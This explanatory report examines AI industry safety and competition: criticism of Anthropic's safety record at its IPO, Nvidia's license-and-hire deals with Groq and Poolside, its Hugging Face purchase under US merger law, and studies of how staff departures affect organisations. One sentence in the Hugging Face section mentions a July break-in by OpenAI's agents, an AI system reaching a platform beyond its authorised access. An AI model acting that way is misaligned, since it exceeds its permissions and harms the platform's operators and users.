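On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the center said that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

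*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They included Nobel laureates, a former OpenAI researcher, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants development to go faster. People with such different aims are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do, so the number of signatures is better evidence of distrust than of any particular failing.

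The word "quietly" hardly fits the February change, because Anthropic published a long explanation the same day. The charge that Anthropic is racing is more serious. Anthropic answers that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. That might be true, but any company with a less careful rival could use the same argument to justify almost any release. The argument also weakens the case for founding Anthropic, since each additional strong competitor makes it harder for the others to slow down. The public offering raised more than $81 billion, and shareholders who paid that much will expect Anthropic to keep up.

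The founders' safety culture has therefore partly survived. Anthropic kept its existing protections, its reporting channel and its habit of explaining its risks, and added regular risk reports, but it gave up the promise that would have been hardest to keep. We don't know whether its staff still have what INSAG-4 calls a questioning attitude, because outside reviewers have mainly had published documents to judge by.

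### Did the move weaken other laboratories or raise their standards?

The argument that concentrating safety researchers at one company does harm rests mainly on the example of OpenAI. Two leaders of its alignment research left for Anthropic within three months. Only researchers at the company building a model can examine it before release, argue for a delay or refuse to sign its safety report. When they leave, the models they used to check still reach hundreds of millions of people. Each departure may also make it harder for the remaining critics to win arguments, and so encourage more of them to leave.

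Researchers who were unhappy at OpenAI might have had little influence if they had stayed. Leike's team reportedly could not get the computing power it had been promised. Those who left gave OpenAI a competitor for safety-minded staff and customers, and that competitor published a safety policy that OpenAI soon followed with a similar one. The third version of Anthropic's policy adds a commitment to try to match rivals' protections when they are more effective and cost about the same. If other companies did the same, such an improvement at one would spread to the rest.

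Both effects may have happened, because written policies spread between companies more easily than people's judgment does. OpenAI could adopt something like Anthropic's policy in three months, but it could not copy the judgment of people who knew when to distrust a test result, nor could it give their successors the same standing to object. Anthropic seems to have raised the standard of what other laboratories promise and publish, though there is much less evidence that it made their models safer.

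Researchers could settle more of this if each laboratory published the share of its staff and computing power devoted to safety, and how often safety staff have delayed a launch. If the departures weakened safety work at OpenAI, its figures should have fallen after 2020 and 2024 relative to those of laboratories that lost few people to Anthropic, and stayed low even after OpenAI hired replacements. OpenAI's internal records could show whether it created its framework in response to Anthropic's policy or to governments.

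Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is also a natural test of whether rivals had been following the company. If they had, some of them should now weaken their own promises to pause, as Williams and Freund feared. If those promises reflected the convictions of their own staff or the demands of regulators, the companies should keep them. Researchers would need to compare the policies before and after February and check what each company did when one of its models crossed a threshold.

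## Nvidia's deals with Groq and Poolside, and US merger review

Nvidia supplies roughly 90% of the high-end chips in AI data centers. Between September 2025 and August 2026, it made license-and-hire deals with the startups Enfabrica, Groq and Poolside. It then agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The US Justice Department has been asking questions about both the Groq deal and the Hugging Face purchase, so we can compare how US law applies to a license-and-hire deal and an outright purchase by the same buyer.

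### Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running an AI model after it has been trained. Nvidia's chips handle both training and inference, but Groq advertised its own as up to ten times more energy-efficient at running large language models. On December 24, 2025, the companies announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology. Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia. Groq continued as an independent company under a new chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025).

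Reports differ on how many others went with them. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) mentions only Groq's top engineers, while *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工* (杨) reports that most of the staff moved.

The price is also unclear. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators who wrote to Nvidia about the deal, used the press figure of $20 billion. Nvidia's annual accounts list a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia still owed $986 million in late July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). The $3 billion difference between the two totals may be pay that the recruits earn by staying, which accountants normally treat as an employment cost rather than part of the purchase price. The published figures do not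 confirm this.

Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85% of the total, as goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of separately identifiable assets. Under US accounting rules, a company can record goodwill only when it has acquired a business, and goodwill includes the value of an experienced team. Nvidia announced the deal as a license but accounted for it as the purchase of a business. Merger law defines a business differently, so this does not prove that Nvidia broke the law. But it suggests that most of the value lay outside the technology, whereas in Microsoft's deal with Inflection the license officially made up nearly all of the price.

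On March 16, 2026, soon after the deal, Nvidia announced a new inference processor based on Groq's technology. Groq raised $650 million after the deal and another $350 million by August, when investors, including Nvidia, valued the company at $3.5 billion, about a fifth of what Nvidia had paid for the license and staff.

The Groq deal may already have left Nvidia's customers with one fewer alternative. OpenAI had reportedly been considering Groq's chips for some inference work, but the talks ended after the announcement. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. It might have chosen Nvidia anyway, since a startup would have struggled to supply so much.

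### Poolside

Poolside develops AI models that write software, mainly for governments and defense. According to a letter it sent to its investors, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive license to Model Factory, the internal system Poolside used to build its models, and to offer jobs to 109 of the startup's employees. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1 billion in Poolside, valuing the company at $12 billion before the investment. Poolside told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", and that it would distribute the $6 billion to them by the end of 2027.

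Poolside was in trouble before Nvidia's offer. At the end of 2025 it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 AI chips, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy*. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. If Poolside's safety work weakens, a shortage of computing power could be as much a cause as the loss of staff. Because the license fee goes to investors, the deal leaves Poolside with $1 billion of new money, half of what it had tried to raise.

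Poolside's three founders are staying, unlike the founders or top executives of Inflection, Character.AI and Groq, but many of its engineers have offers to leave. Keeping the founders should help Poolside honor its promises to customers, because the people who made those promises are still in charge. It may do less to preserve tacit knowledge, since the engineers who trained the models probably know more than the founders about how the models fail. The reports do not say how many of the 109 people with offers accepted, or whether any of them tested the models for safety.

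### Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion and promised to keep its platform open. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Justice Department officials are asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. The department declined to comment on the inquiry but said it would keep prioritizing the advancement of "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI.

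| | Groq | Poolside | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2025 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Price | $17 billion or $20 billion | $6 billion license, $1 billion stake | $12.9 billion |
| Who moves | Top executives and other staff | Up to 109 employees, but no founders | The whole company |
| Duties to users | Stay with Groq | Stay with Poolside | Pass to Nvidia with the company |
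| Reported inquiry | Began after the announcement | None | Began before closing |

Nvidia closed the Groq deal and paid $13 billion within about a month of announcing it, but it expects the Hugging Face deal to take at least several months to close. Unlike the Groq deal, the Hugging Face deal would keep the staff and their responsibilities under one owner. The people who dealt with the July break-in by OpenAI's agents would join Nvidia along with the platform they protect, unless they chose to leave.

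### What companies must report

The HSR Act covers purchases of voting shares and assets. Since February 17, 2026, companies have had to report most deals worth more than $133.9 million to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). They must then wait before closing, usually for 30 days, or longer if the agencies demand more documents. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is far above the threshold.

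An exclusive license counts as an asset because it can prevent everyone else, including the owner, from using the licensed technology. The FTC has generally not treated a non-exclusive license as an acquisition, so Nvidia's $17 billion payment to Groq did not by itself create a duty to report the deal.

The authorities have not treated a workforce as an asset either. According to McKee and Alhorr, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition has suggested that they might start. Ryan Quillian, a lawyer formerly at the FTC, objected that labor is not a commodity under the Clayton Act. But Congress wrote that provision in 1914 to protect labor unions from antitrust suits, and it does not clearly settle whether a team that already works together is part of the business it works for.

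Shares are easier to classify. Nvidia's $1 billion would buy about 7.7% of Poolside, a stake well above the reporting threshold if the shares carry votes. The HSR Act exempts stakes of up to 10% held purely as an investment, but Nvidia may find it hard to claim that exemption because it has also licensed Poolside's main software and is hiring its engineers. HSR filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia made one. Any filing would have concerned the stake and might have covered little of the hiring.

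Another rule is meant to catch evasion. If companies adopt a structure "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to report, the authorities must ignore the structure and judge the substance of the deal. The government would have to prove that Nvidia chose a license for this purpose, and then that the deal was in substance a purchase of shares or assets. Nvidia could answer that it wanted to move quickly, but that defense is awkward because part of the time buyers save with a license is the waiting period itself.

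### Challenging a deal that nobody reported

A deal that falls outside the HSR Act is still subject to section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits a company from acquiring shares or "any part of the assets" of another if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. Section 7 applies to deals of any size, and the authorities can sue after a deal has closed.

The first difficulty is showing that a company acquired anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that antitrust law generally looks for a change of control and that a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. Section 7 is worded more broadly, since acquiring part of a company's assets can be enough. But Quillian thought the section would be hard to apply to deals with no transfer of shares or assets and no exclusive license. Nvidia's accounts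 could help the government because they record the acquisition of a business.

The government must also define a market, show that harm to competition is reasonably probable, and show that the deal would cause it. Groq was tiny in a market for all AI chips, but it could have been an important challenger in a market for inference chips, where Nvidia faces more competition. Under either definition, a court would have to estimate how well Groq would have done on its own.

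Other laws offer limited help. McKee and Alhorr report Quillian's view that courts would probably find the harm too speculative under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. He said that the US had no established enforcement mechanism against talent hoarding. A federal appeals court did accept in *Universal Analytics v. MacNeal-Schwendler* (1990) that a company could break the law by hiring people to deny them to a competitor instead of using them. But the employer won because it had given its recruits real work, and Nvidia could make the same argument about Groq's engineers.

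The maximum penalty for failing to report a deal is $53,088 a day at the 2025 rate, which is small for a company of Nvidia's size. If a court found that Nvidia should have reported the Groq deal and counted every day from the announcement to December 5, 2026, the maximum would be about $18 million. That is 0.1% of the deal's price, and about what Nvidia earned every 40 minutes in the six months to July 2026.

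A violation of section 7 can have larger consequences, because a court may order a buyer to give up what it acquired. A court can make a buyer sell a factory, but it cannot force Ross and Madra to return to Groq. It could instead cancel Nvidia's license, or order Nvidia to share improvements to Groq's designs with competitors. According to Stanciuc, the government could seek fines over the Groq deal but is unlikely to force Nvidia to unwind it.

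### The authorities' response in 2026

On January 15, 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that the agency could examine talent deals even when companies had filed nothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). He was concerned that companies might hire people to keep them from rivals, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". According to the law firm Proskauer, Meador also warned that the risk is greater where contracts stop workers from changing jobs.

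The next day the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure they were not a way around merger review (*US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). He said the FTC might issue guidance but would judge each deal individually rather than set general rules, and would quickly step aside if a deal was legal. This approach avoids treating all team hires alike, but it leaves companies uncertain and lets them complete many deals before a court rules.

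In February, Warren, Blumenthal and Ron Wyden wrote to both agencies that license-and-hire deals "function as de facto mergers". On March 19, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia to ask why it had not simply bought Groq, what share of the workforce it was hiring and who would own Groq's chip designs. They did not ask what would happen to the customers who depended on Groq or to any safety obligations Groq had.

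A week later, the FTC's top antitrust official said that these deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). Omar Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called them a "red flag".

The Justice Department opened an inquiry into Nvidia shortly after the Groq announcement and sent the company a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The inquiry became public only in September. Nvidia replied that Groq's story showed the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs. Stanciuc observes that this reply defended the deal's outcome but did not explain why Nvidia had structured the deal as it did.

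Neither agency appears to have sued over any license-and-hire deal in AI by early December 2026. The department had also examined Google's deal with Character.AI without announcing an outcome. Nvidia signed a similarly structured deal with Poolside about eight months after the Groq deal, so any scrutiny it had received by then did not deter it.

### Why a company might hire people it cannot use well

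Meador's concern has a basis in economic theory. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) presents a model in which hoarding talent can be profitable even though the team would do better work elsewhere.

In the model, two equally strong companies compete in one market and a startup sells something unrelated in another, so buying the startup does not remove a competitor. Each company may be a good or a poor match for the startup's team, and only the company itself knows which. A well-matched buyer gets more value from the team than the startup does, while a poorly matched one gets less. One company finds the startup first and can make an offer before its rival can. Whichever company buys the startup closes it and moves the staff into its own business, which makes the buyer more efficient and hurts its competitor.

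The table, in millions of dollars, applies the paper's formulas to invented numbers. It assumes a good match lowers the buyer's production cost by $3 a unit and a poor match by $1.50. The startup earns $6 million on its own, so its owner will accept $6 million for it.

| Outcome | First company's profit | Rival's profit | Startup owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys the startup | 4 | 4 | 6 |
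| First company buys, poor match | 9 − 6 = 3 | 2.25 | 6 |
| Rival buys, good match | 1 | 16 − 6 = 10 | 6 |

Suppose the first company is a poor match for the startup. Buying it would add $5 million to the company's profit but cost $6 million, for a net loss of $1 million. If the company doesn't buy, a rival that is a good match will, and the first company's profit will fall from $4 million to $1 million. Buying is therefore worthwhile if the rival has at least a one-in-three chance of being a good match, because a one-in-three chance of losing $3 million is an average loss of $1 million. At even odds, the first company would make $2.5 million on average by waiting and $3 million by buying.

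Their main result generalizes this calculation. A well-matched company always buys. A poorly matched company buys when

p ≥ (c − g) / d

where p is the probability that its rival is a good match, c is the startup's price, g is the increase in the buyer's profit before paying that price, and d is the profit it would lose if a well-matched rival bought the startup. In the example, this is (6 − 5) / 3, or one third.

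The purchase is rational but wasteful. The first company and the startup earned $10 million separately, but they earn only $9 million together. A well-matched rival would have earned $16 million with the same team.

Customers can still gain if the buyer passes on some of its lower costs, but the startup's own customers lose its product. Whether a ban on these purchases would help depends on how common good matches are. Suppose the startup's product is worth $3.5 million to its customers beyond what they pay. On these numbers, a ban would benefit consumers overall only if the probability of a good match were between about 33% and 58%, because below that range poorly matched companies don't buy, and above it enough buyers are good matches to make up for the bad ones.

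In the model, hoarding is most likely when there are few competitors, especially if a dominant company faces a challenger. That resembles Nvidia's position. But hoarding is less likely if several companies can bid at once or the startup can demand a high price. Those conditions may have applied to Groq, which was well known and sold its license for $17 billion. Groq also competed with Nvidia, so an authority could make the more familiar objection that the deal removed a rival. The new inference processor suggests that Nvidia wanted to use the team as well as keep it from others.

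Benkert and colleagues also explain that if a company buys a patent its rival could use better, both can profit from a license, but a company cannot license its employees because it does not own them. Other chipmakers can still license Groq's technology after the deal, but Warren and Blumenthal argue that a license will be worth less to them now that the people who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia.

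### Quasi-mergers

Alexandros Kazimirov, writing for the antitrust publication ProMarket, calls license-and-hire deals quasi-mergers. He thinks the buyers are not especially interested in the technology. The license fee mainly pays off investors, and part of it may keep the remaining company going. He examined the 2024 deals at Character.AI, Inflection and Adept. All three startups had been developing both language models and applications but afterwards concentrated on applications. Their buyers put the recruits in charge of internal AI units and soon released models of their own.

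Kazimirov accepts that the startups might have needed to change direction anyway. Because it is hard to prove what would have happened without any one deal, he proposes that authorities look at several together. They would compare how close the startup's product was to the buyer's, how much the buyer overpaid, whether the license was exclusive, and whether the startup dropped its product. He ranks Google's deal as the most likely to have harmed competition, then Microsoft's, then Amazon's.

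Under the same test, the Groq deal would probably rank above Nvidia's other two license-and-hire deals, because Groq's product was the closest to Nvidia's. Enfabrica, for which Nvidia reportedly paid about $900 million, made technology for connecting large numbers of AI chips, and Poolside developed models that run on such chips. Together, the deals gave Nvidia expertise at several stages of AI production, which an authority might miss if it judged each deal alone. But a series of deals is only circumstantial evidence. Nvidia might have had a different reason for each one, and its licenses were non-exclusive.

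Kazimirov suggests two ways to bring such deals within merger law. Authorities could treat the engineers as assets the startup sold, or argue that the deal was in fact a merger, whatever the contract called it. He opposes any remedy that stops people from changing jobs. He wants a buyer that takes over a developer in this way to give up a proportionate amount of influence over the other AI companies it depends on. This would restrict the buyer without punishing the employees, but it is hard to say how much influence over one company matches the value of another's engineers.

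### The case against stricter review

The best argument against stricter review is about workers. Laura-Lucia Richter, an economist at Google, told a panel described by McKee and Alhorr that license-and-hire deals help people change jobs by releasing them from noncompete agreements. She also thought it odd to accuse buyers of suppressing wages when AI researchers are earning so much. Google has made several of these deals, but her points don't depend on who makes them. The FTC supports workers' freedom to change jobs, so it would be in an awkward position if it tried to stop a hundred workers from accepting better ones.

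But a reporting requirement could delay a coordinated payment for a license and a team while leaving individuals free to resign. The employees the buyer does not choose also have an interest in the matter, since they may be left at a weakened company.

A second concern is that investors may fund fewer startups, and founders may start fewer, if authorities make it harder for large companies to buy them. Startups often fail, and investors accept that risk partly because they might be able to sell the successful ones. Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School warned the panel about this effect, but he also acknowledged that license-and-hire deals could make it harder for startups to recruit if employees expect the founders to leave without them. That could also reduce the number of startups, so it isn't clear that leaving the deals alone is the best way to encourage new ones.

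Stanton also thought that high turnover undermined the talent-hoarding theory. He said that people who arrive through such deals are about 25% more likely than direct hires to leave in a given year. But in a model by Benkert and colleagues, companies that hoard talent hire more people in good times and may lay off more in bad ones, so turnover alone does not show whether a company is hoarding. It would help to know whether the recruits had useful work before they left, and whether they left by choice.

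### Can merger review protect safety?

Section 7 has no test for whether a deal makes AI systems more dangerous. As in the UK, an authority could try to treat safety as part of a product's quality, but it would need evidence that the companies had been competing on safety. Competition can also weaken safety, as when a company rushes out a model to stay ahead, but US courts are reluctant to consider this effect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering.

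A merger review that tests for harm to competition can miss risks to users. An authority reviewing Google's deal with Character.AI, for example, might have found no harm to competition and cleared the deal without asking who would look after the app's teenage users.

Review could still help indirectly, because a waiting period gives departing engineers time to write down what they know and train their successors, although the HSR Act doesn't require them to. A settlement could also require companies to transfer safety procedures and unwritten knowledge, as in the orders Fridman found, but the authorities can seek a settlement only when a deal threatens competition.

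The Hugging Face inquiry bears on safety as well as competition because researchers outside the large laboratories use the platform to obtain and examine open models. If Nvidia favored some developers or restricted access, it could harm both its rivals and independent safety research. A condition that keeps the platform open would protect both, whatever the Justice Department's reason for imposing it.

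The current merger rules may also make safety worse by influencing which deals companies choose. A license-and-hire deal avoids the wait for approval that an acquisition can require, which gives companies another reason to separate the people who understand a product from the duty to keep it safe. Reviewing both kinds of deal the same way would remove that incentive, but buyers would still have other reasons to avoid taking on the liabilities.

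### The request for an antitrust exemption

AI companies have argued that antitrust law hinders safety. In October 2026 it emerged that they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to slow AI development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shut out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

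An agreement between competitors to delay better products could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if they made it because they feared the products were dangerous. An exemption from the act would weaken Anthropic's argument that it cannot risk slowing down alone, since it could then ask its rivals to slow down too.

But the administration's suspicion is reasonable. The companies that would agree to a slowdown are already ahead, and they would gain time to profit from their existing models. A broad exemption might also let them agree not to hire each other's staff. That would end talent raids between them, but the Justice Department made Google, Apple and other technology companies give up similar agreements in 2010 because they harmed workers. Researchers who lost confidence in OpenAI's safety work could move to Anthropic partly because the two companies had no such agreement.

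A narrower exemption could cover only shared safety tests and temporary pauses, under government supervision, and exclude agreements on prices or hiring. It still would not bind developers that refused to join, and supervisors would need enough expertise to judge whether a pause was necessary or merely convenient for the developers.

### Proposals for changing the rules

The FTC official's idea of treating people as assets would bring the largest license-and-hire deals into the HSR process. The authorities would have to decide how many people make a team and how to value them, or the rule might also cover ordinary recruitment. They could use the payment to the startup as a guide. This approach would cover the Groq and Poolside deals, but not Uber's talent raid at Carnegie Mellon, because Uber paid nothing for the university's consent to the hiring.

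The EU offers a lighter model. Under its Digital Markets Act, the largest technology platforms must tell the European Commission about their acquisitions, even those below the usual thresholds, and McKee and Alhorr report that this can include team hires. A similar US rule would end arguments about whether a company had hidden a deal, and it would leave people free to move as long as notice did not come with a waiting period. But the authorities would still have to prove harm to competition before they could change a deal.

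A rule to protect safety would work better outside merger law. Congress or a state could require any AI developer that loses a large part of its technical staff to name the people now responsible for its safety tests, incident reports and public commitments. The rule could apply after a talent raid, a license-and-hire deal or a wave of resignations, because the danger to users does not depend on how the staff left. It would not restore lost tacit knowledge, and a failing startup might name someone with no time or money to do the work, so the rule could also require a buyer that pays for a license to set aside part of the fee for safety work at the remaining company. Under the reported terms, none of the $6 billion that Poolside plans to give its investors is reserved for that work.

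## What studies of team moves and staff losses have measured

The AI cases are few, and in several of them the organization was already running short of money when people left. Economists and health researchers have studied much larger numbers of people who changed employers, lost colleagues or worked in hospitals with high turnover. The studies described here measured whether skill carries over when people move, what happens to the people left behind and, in the hospital studies, the number of deaths. None of them measured safety at an AI developer.

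### Whether skill moves with people

Stock analysts each cover one industry and write reports for investors. Their skills ought to transfer easily between banks, because an analyst who moves usually keeps the same industry and clients. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) studied 1,052 star analysts at 78 investment banks in the United States from 1988 to 1996. Stars were analysts whom professional investors had voted among the best in their industry in a trade magazine's annual rankings.

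After a move, the star analysts' performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The size of the drop depended on the kind of move, according to the same article and a later paper by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008).

| Kind of move | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | Among the largest falls |
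| Between similar banks | A fall that lasted two years |
| From a smaller bank to one of the biggest | No significant fall, but no gain |
| Alone | Among the largest falls |
| With colleagues | No significant fall |

Analysts relied heavily on their bank's data, assistants and sales staff. One who had left Merrill Lynch spent three days trying to get information that an assistant there would have found in under an hour. Safety testers similarly depend on incident logs, grading software and colleagues who remember earlier failures. If testers are like the analysts, one who moves alone to a company with poor tools will be less useful, at least at first, while a team that moves together will keep more of its skill.

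Moving as a group did not guarantee success. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, 70 of its staff went together to County NatWest, and most left within two years. Prudential Securities hired 30 senior bankers and 12 star analysts within five months, but soon made losses and fired a quarter of the stars. These hand-picked examples are compatible with the averages, because a team can stay skilled and still quit or cost more than it earns.

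Groysberg and colleagues also found that a star's arrival often hurt the star's new group. Managers who resented the newcomer's pay avoided the star and withheld information. This gives some support to Dario Amodei's objection to very unequal pay. A colleague who withholds market data might also withhold a safety warning, but the interviews were with bankers and did not cover safety.

The analysts chose when to move, and some may have left at their peak, when their rankings were about to slip anyway. The researchers compared them with analysts who stayed, which helps account for this. It is harder to rule out that the analysts who could take a team with them were stronger to begin with.

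*Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US Census records on 3,700 high-tech startups acquired between 1990 and 2011. It compared 230,000 of their employees, not counting founders, with 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year and were similar in pay, age and gender. In the first year after joining, 34% of the acquired workers left, against 12% of the regular hires. At those rates, a buyer that acquired a ten-person safety team would lose about three of its members within a year, compared with about one of ten regular hires. The gap narrowed over the next two years.

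The Census records don't show whether people quit or were fired. Kim left out workers who never really started at the buyer, and found that leavers from both groups were about equally likely to end up unemployed, so firings probably don't explain most of the gap. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the best employees were especially likely to leave, even though buyers usually gave acquired staff stock that vested over three or four years.

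Kim attributes the gap in departure rates to acquired workers not having chosen their new employer. Departures were more common when the buyer was much less like a startup than the company it had bought. In a talent raid or a license-and-hire deal, each recruit accepts an individual offer, so the gap should be smaller. Christopher Stanton's estimate of a 25% higher rate of leaving for license-and-hire deals is consistent with this.

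The published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), found a smaller gap where the founders stayed with the team or the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. Another study, *Acqui-hires*, found that founders tended to leave early when the buyer absorbed their team in a way that did not suit the team's know-how. A buyer that keeps a team with careful safety habits separate is more likely to retain its members and those habits, but the rest of the company will have fewer chances to learn from them.

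### What the organization that loses people loses

The loss at the organization people leave is harder to measure, because trouble there may have caused the departures. Suppose a laboratory publishes 100 papers a year, and a cut in its grant would by itself reduce that to 80. Three researchers see the cut coming and leave, and output falls to 70. Someone comparing the years before and after would attribute all 30 missing papers to the departures, although they caused only ten.

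Economists avoid this problem by studying losses unrelated to the organization's prospects, such as a scientist's death in an accident. If the scientist's colleagues then publish less than similar researchers who lost nobody, the death is probably the reason.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) compared the coauthors of 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research with the coauthors of leading scientists who had not died. It matched the two groups of coauthors on career stage and on how their output had been changing. After the death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Each scientist had 47 coauthors in the data on average, so the combined loss after each death was roughly the normal output of two to four coauthors.

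The loss was larger for coauthors who worked on closely related topics. It was no larger for coauthors of scientists with good connections to the main US funding agency, which suggests that coauthors missed the dead scientist's ideas more than the scientist's influence.

The Nazi dismissals of 1933 and 1934 removed many more people at once. The new government expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" staff from German universities, including 18% of all mathematics professors. The University of Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost none. Universities could not fill most of the posts immediately. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the differences in losses between departments to study the careers of people who earned mathematics PhDs between 1923 and 1938.

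Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and their chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points. The Nazi government chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, so departments did not lose more professors because they were already declining. Nazi rule changed universities in other ways too, but comparing departments within Germany removes the effects of changes that affected all of them equally.

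*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the loss of scientists with wartime bomb damage. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of its physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. AI research depends on computing far more than 1930s science depended on buildings, so this comparison does not show that Poolside's engineers mattered more than the cluster it lost.

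A third paper on the same dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that losing good colleagues from their department did not make the remaining professors less productive, but losing a good coauthor did. Together with the studies of sudden deaths, this suggests that a departure most harms the person's direct collaborators and students who have not yet built a network elsewhere. It fits Herman Herman's experience that NREC's teams coped with losing a few members but not with losing nearly all of them. At an AI company, the staff most at risk would be those who worked on the same systems as the people who left, and new recruits who expected to learn from them.

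Studies of deaths and expulsions probably overstate what an organization loses when people change jobs, because people who change jobs can often still be reached for help. Some of those who left NREC and Inflection, for example, were to help with the handover. But the sudden deaths removed one person at a time, whereas a talent raid can also take the colleagues who would have filled in.

The evidence from AI itself is about professors who left universities voluntarily. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. In their 2022 draft, they count 211 such departures, 149 to jobs in industry and 62 to start companies. They measured how many AI startups the universities' students later founded and how much money those startups raised.

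In one study, an increase of one standard deviation in a measure of departures by tenured professors was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders among students who graduated four to six years later. Those students' startups raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. The study suggests this is because students who were already enrolled had learned something before their professors left.

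The researchers could not rely on sudden deaths, so they tested other explanations for the decline in startups. A weak local economy should have hurt local startups most, but the effect was larger among the 87% of founders who had moved to other cities. A decline across the whole university should also have reduced the number of software companies its graduates founded outside AI, but that number did not fall. Nor did affected universities attract fewer PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships. The departures therefore probably caused the decline, though this is less certain than in the studies of deaths. The number of startups is also a poor measure of safety knowledge. The delay before the decline matters more, because a university can look unharmed for several years after its professors leave.

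### Who gains when people leave

Other researchers sometimes benefit when a field loses a leading figure. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 life scientists who died early. The scientists' collaborators published much less in those fields afterwards. People who had never worked with them published 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, according to the abstract quoted in *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015). Many of these researchers were new to the field and seem to have been reluctant to challenge its leader while that person was alive.

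Similarly, a new team may question a safety test that the old team designed and defended. Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats after its founders left, which may be a partial example.

Moves also spread knowledge between companies. Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that when a company buys a startup, the startup's employees become substantially more likely to found companies. He suggests that buyers often neglect the ideas of the people they acquire, who then pursue them elsewhere. NREC's former staff did something similar when they left Uber and helped found Argo AI and Aurora. Such spin-offs show that technical knowledge can survive a bad match between a team and its employer. A founder could bring safety practices along too, but would have to choose to spend a new company's limited money on them.

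### Staff turnover and deaths in hospitals

Hospitals record both who leaves and which patients die, so researchers can connect turnover to harm directly. *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* (Moscelli, Mello and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a hospital that lost more staff than usual in one month had more deaths among patients admitted the next month. It used monthly records from 2010 to 2019 for all 148 general hospital organizations in England's National Health Service, covering 236,000 nurses, 41,800 senior doctors and 8.1 million patients.

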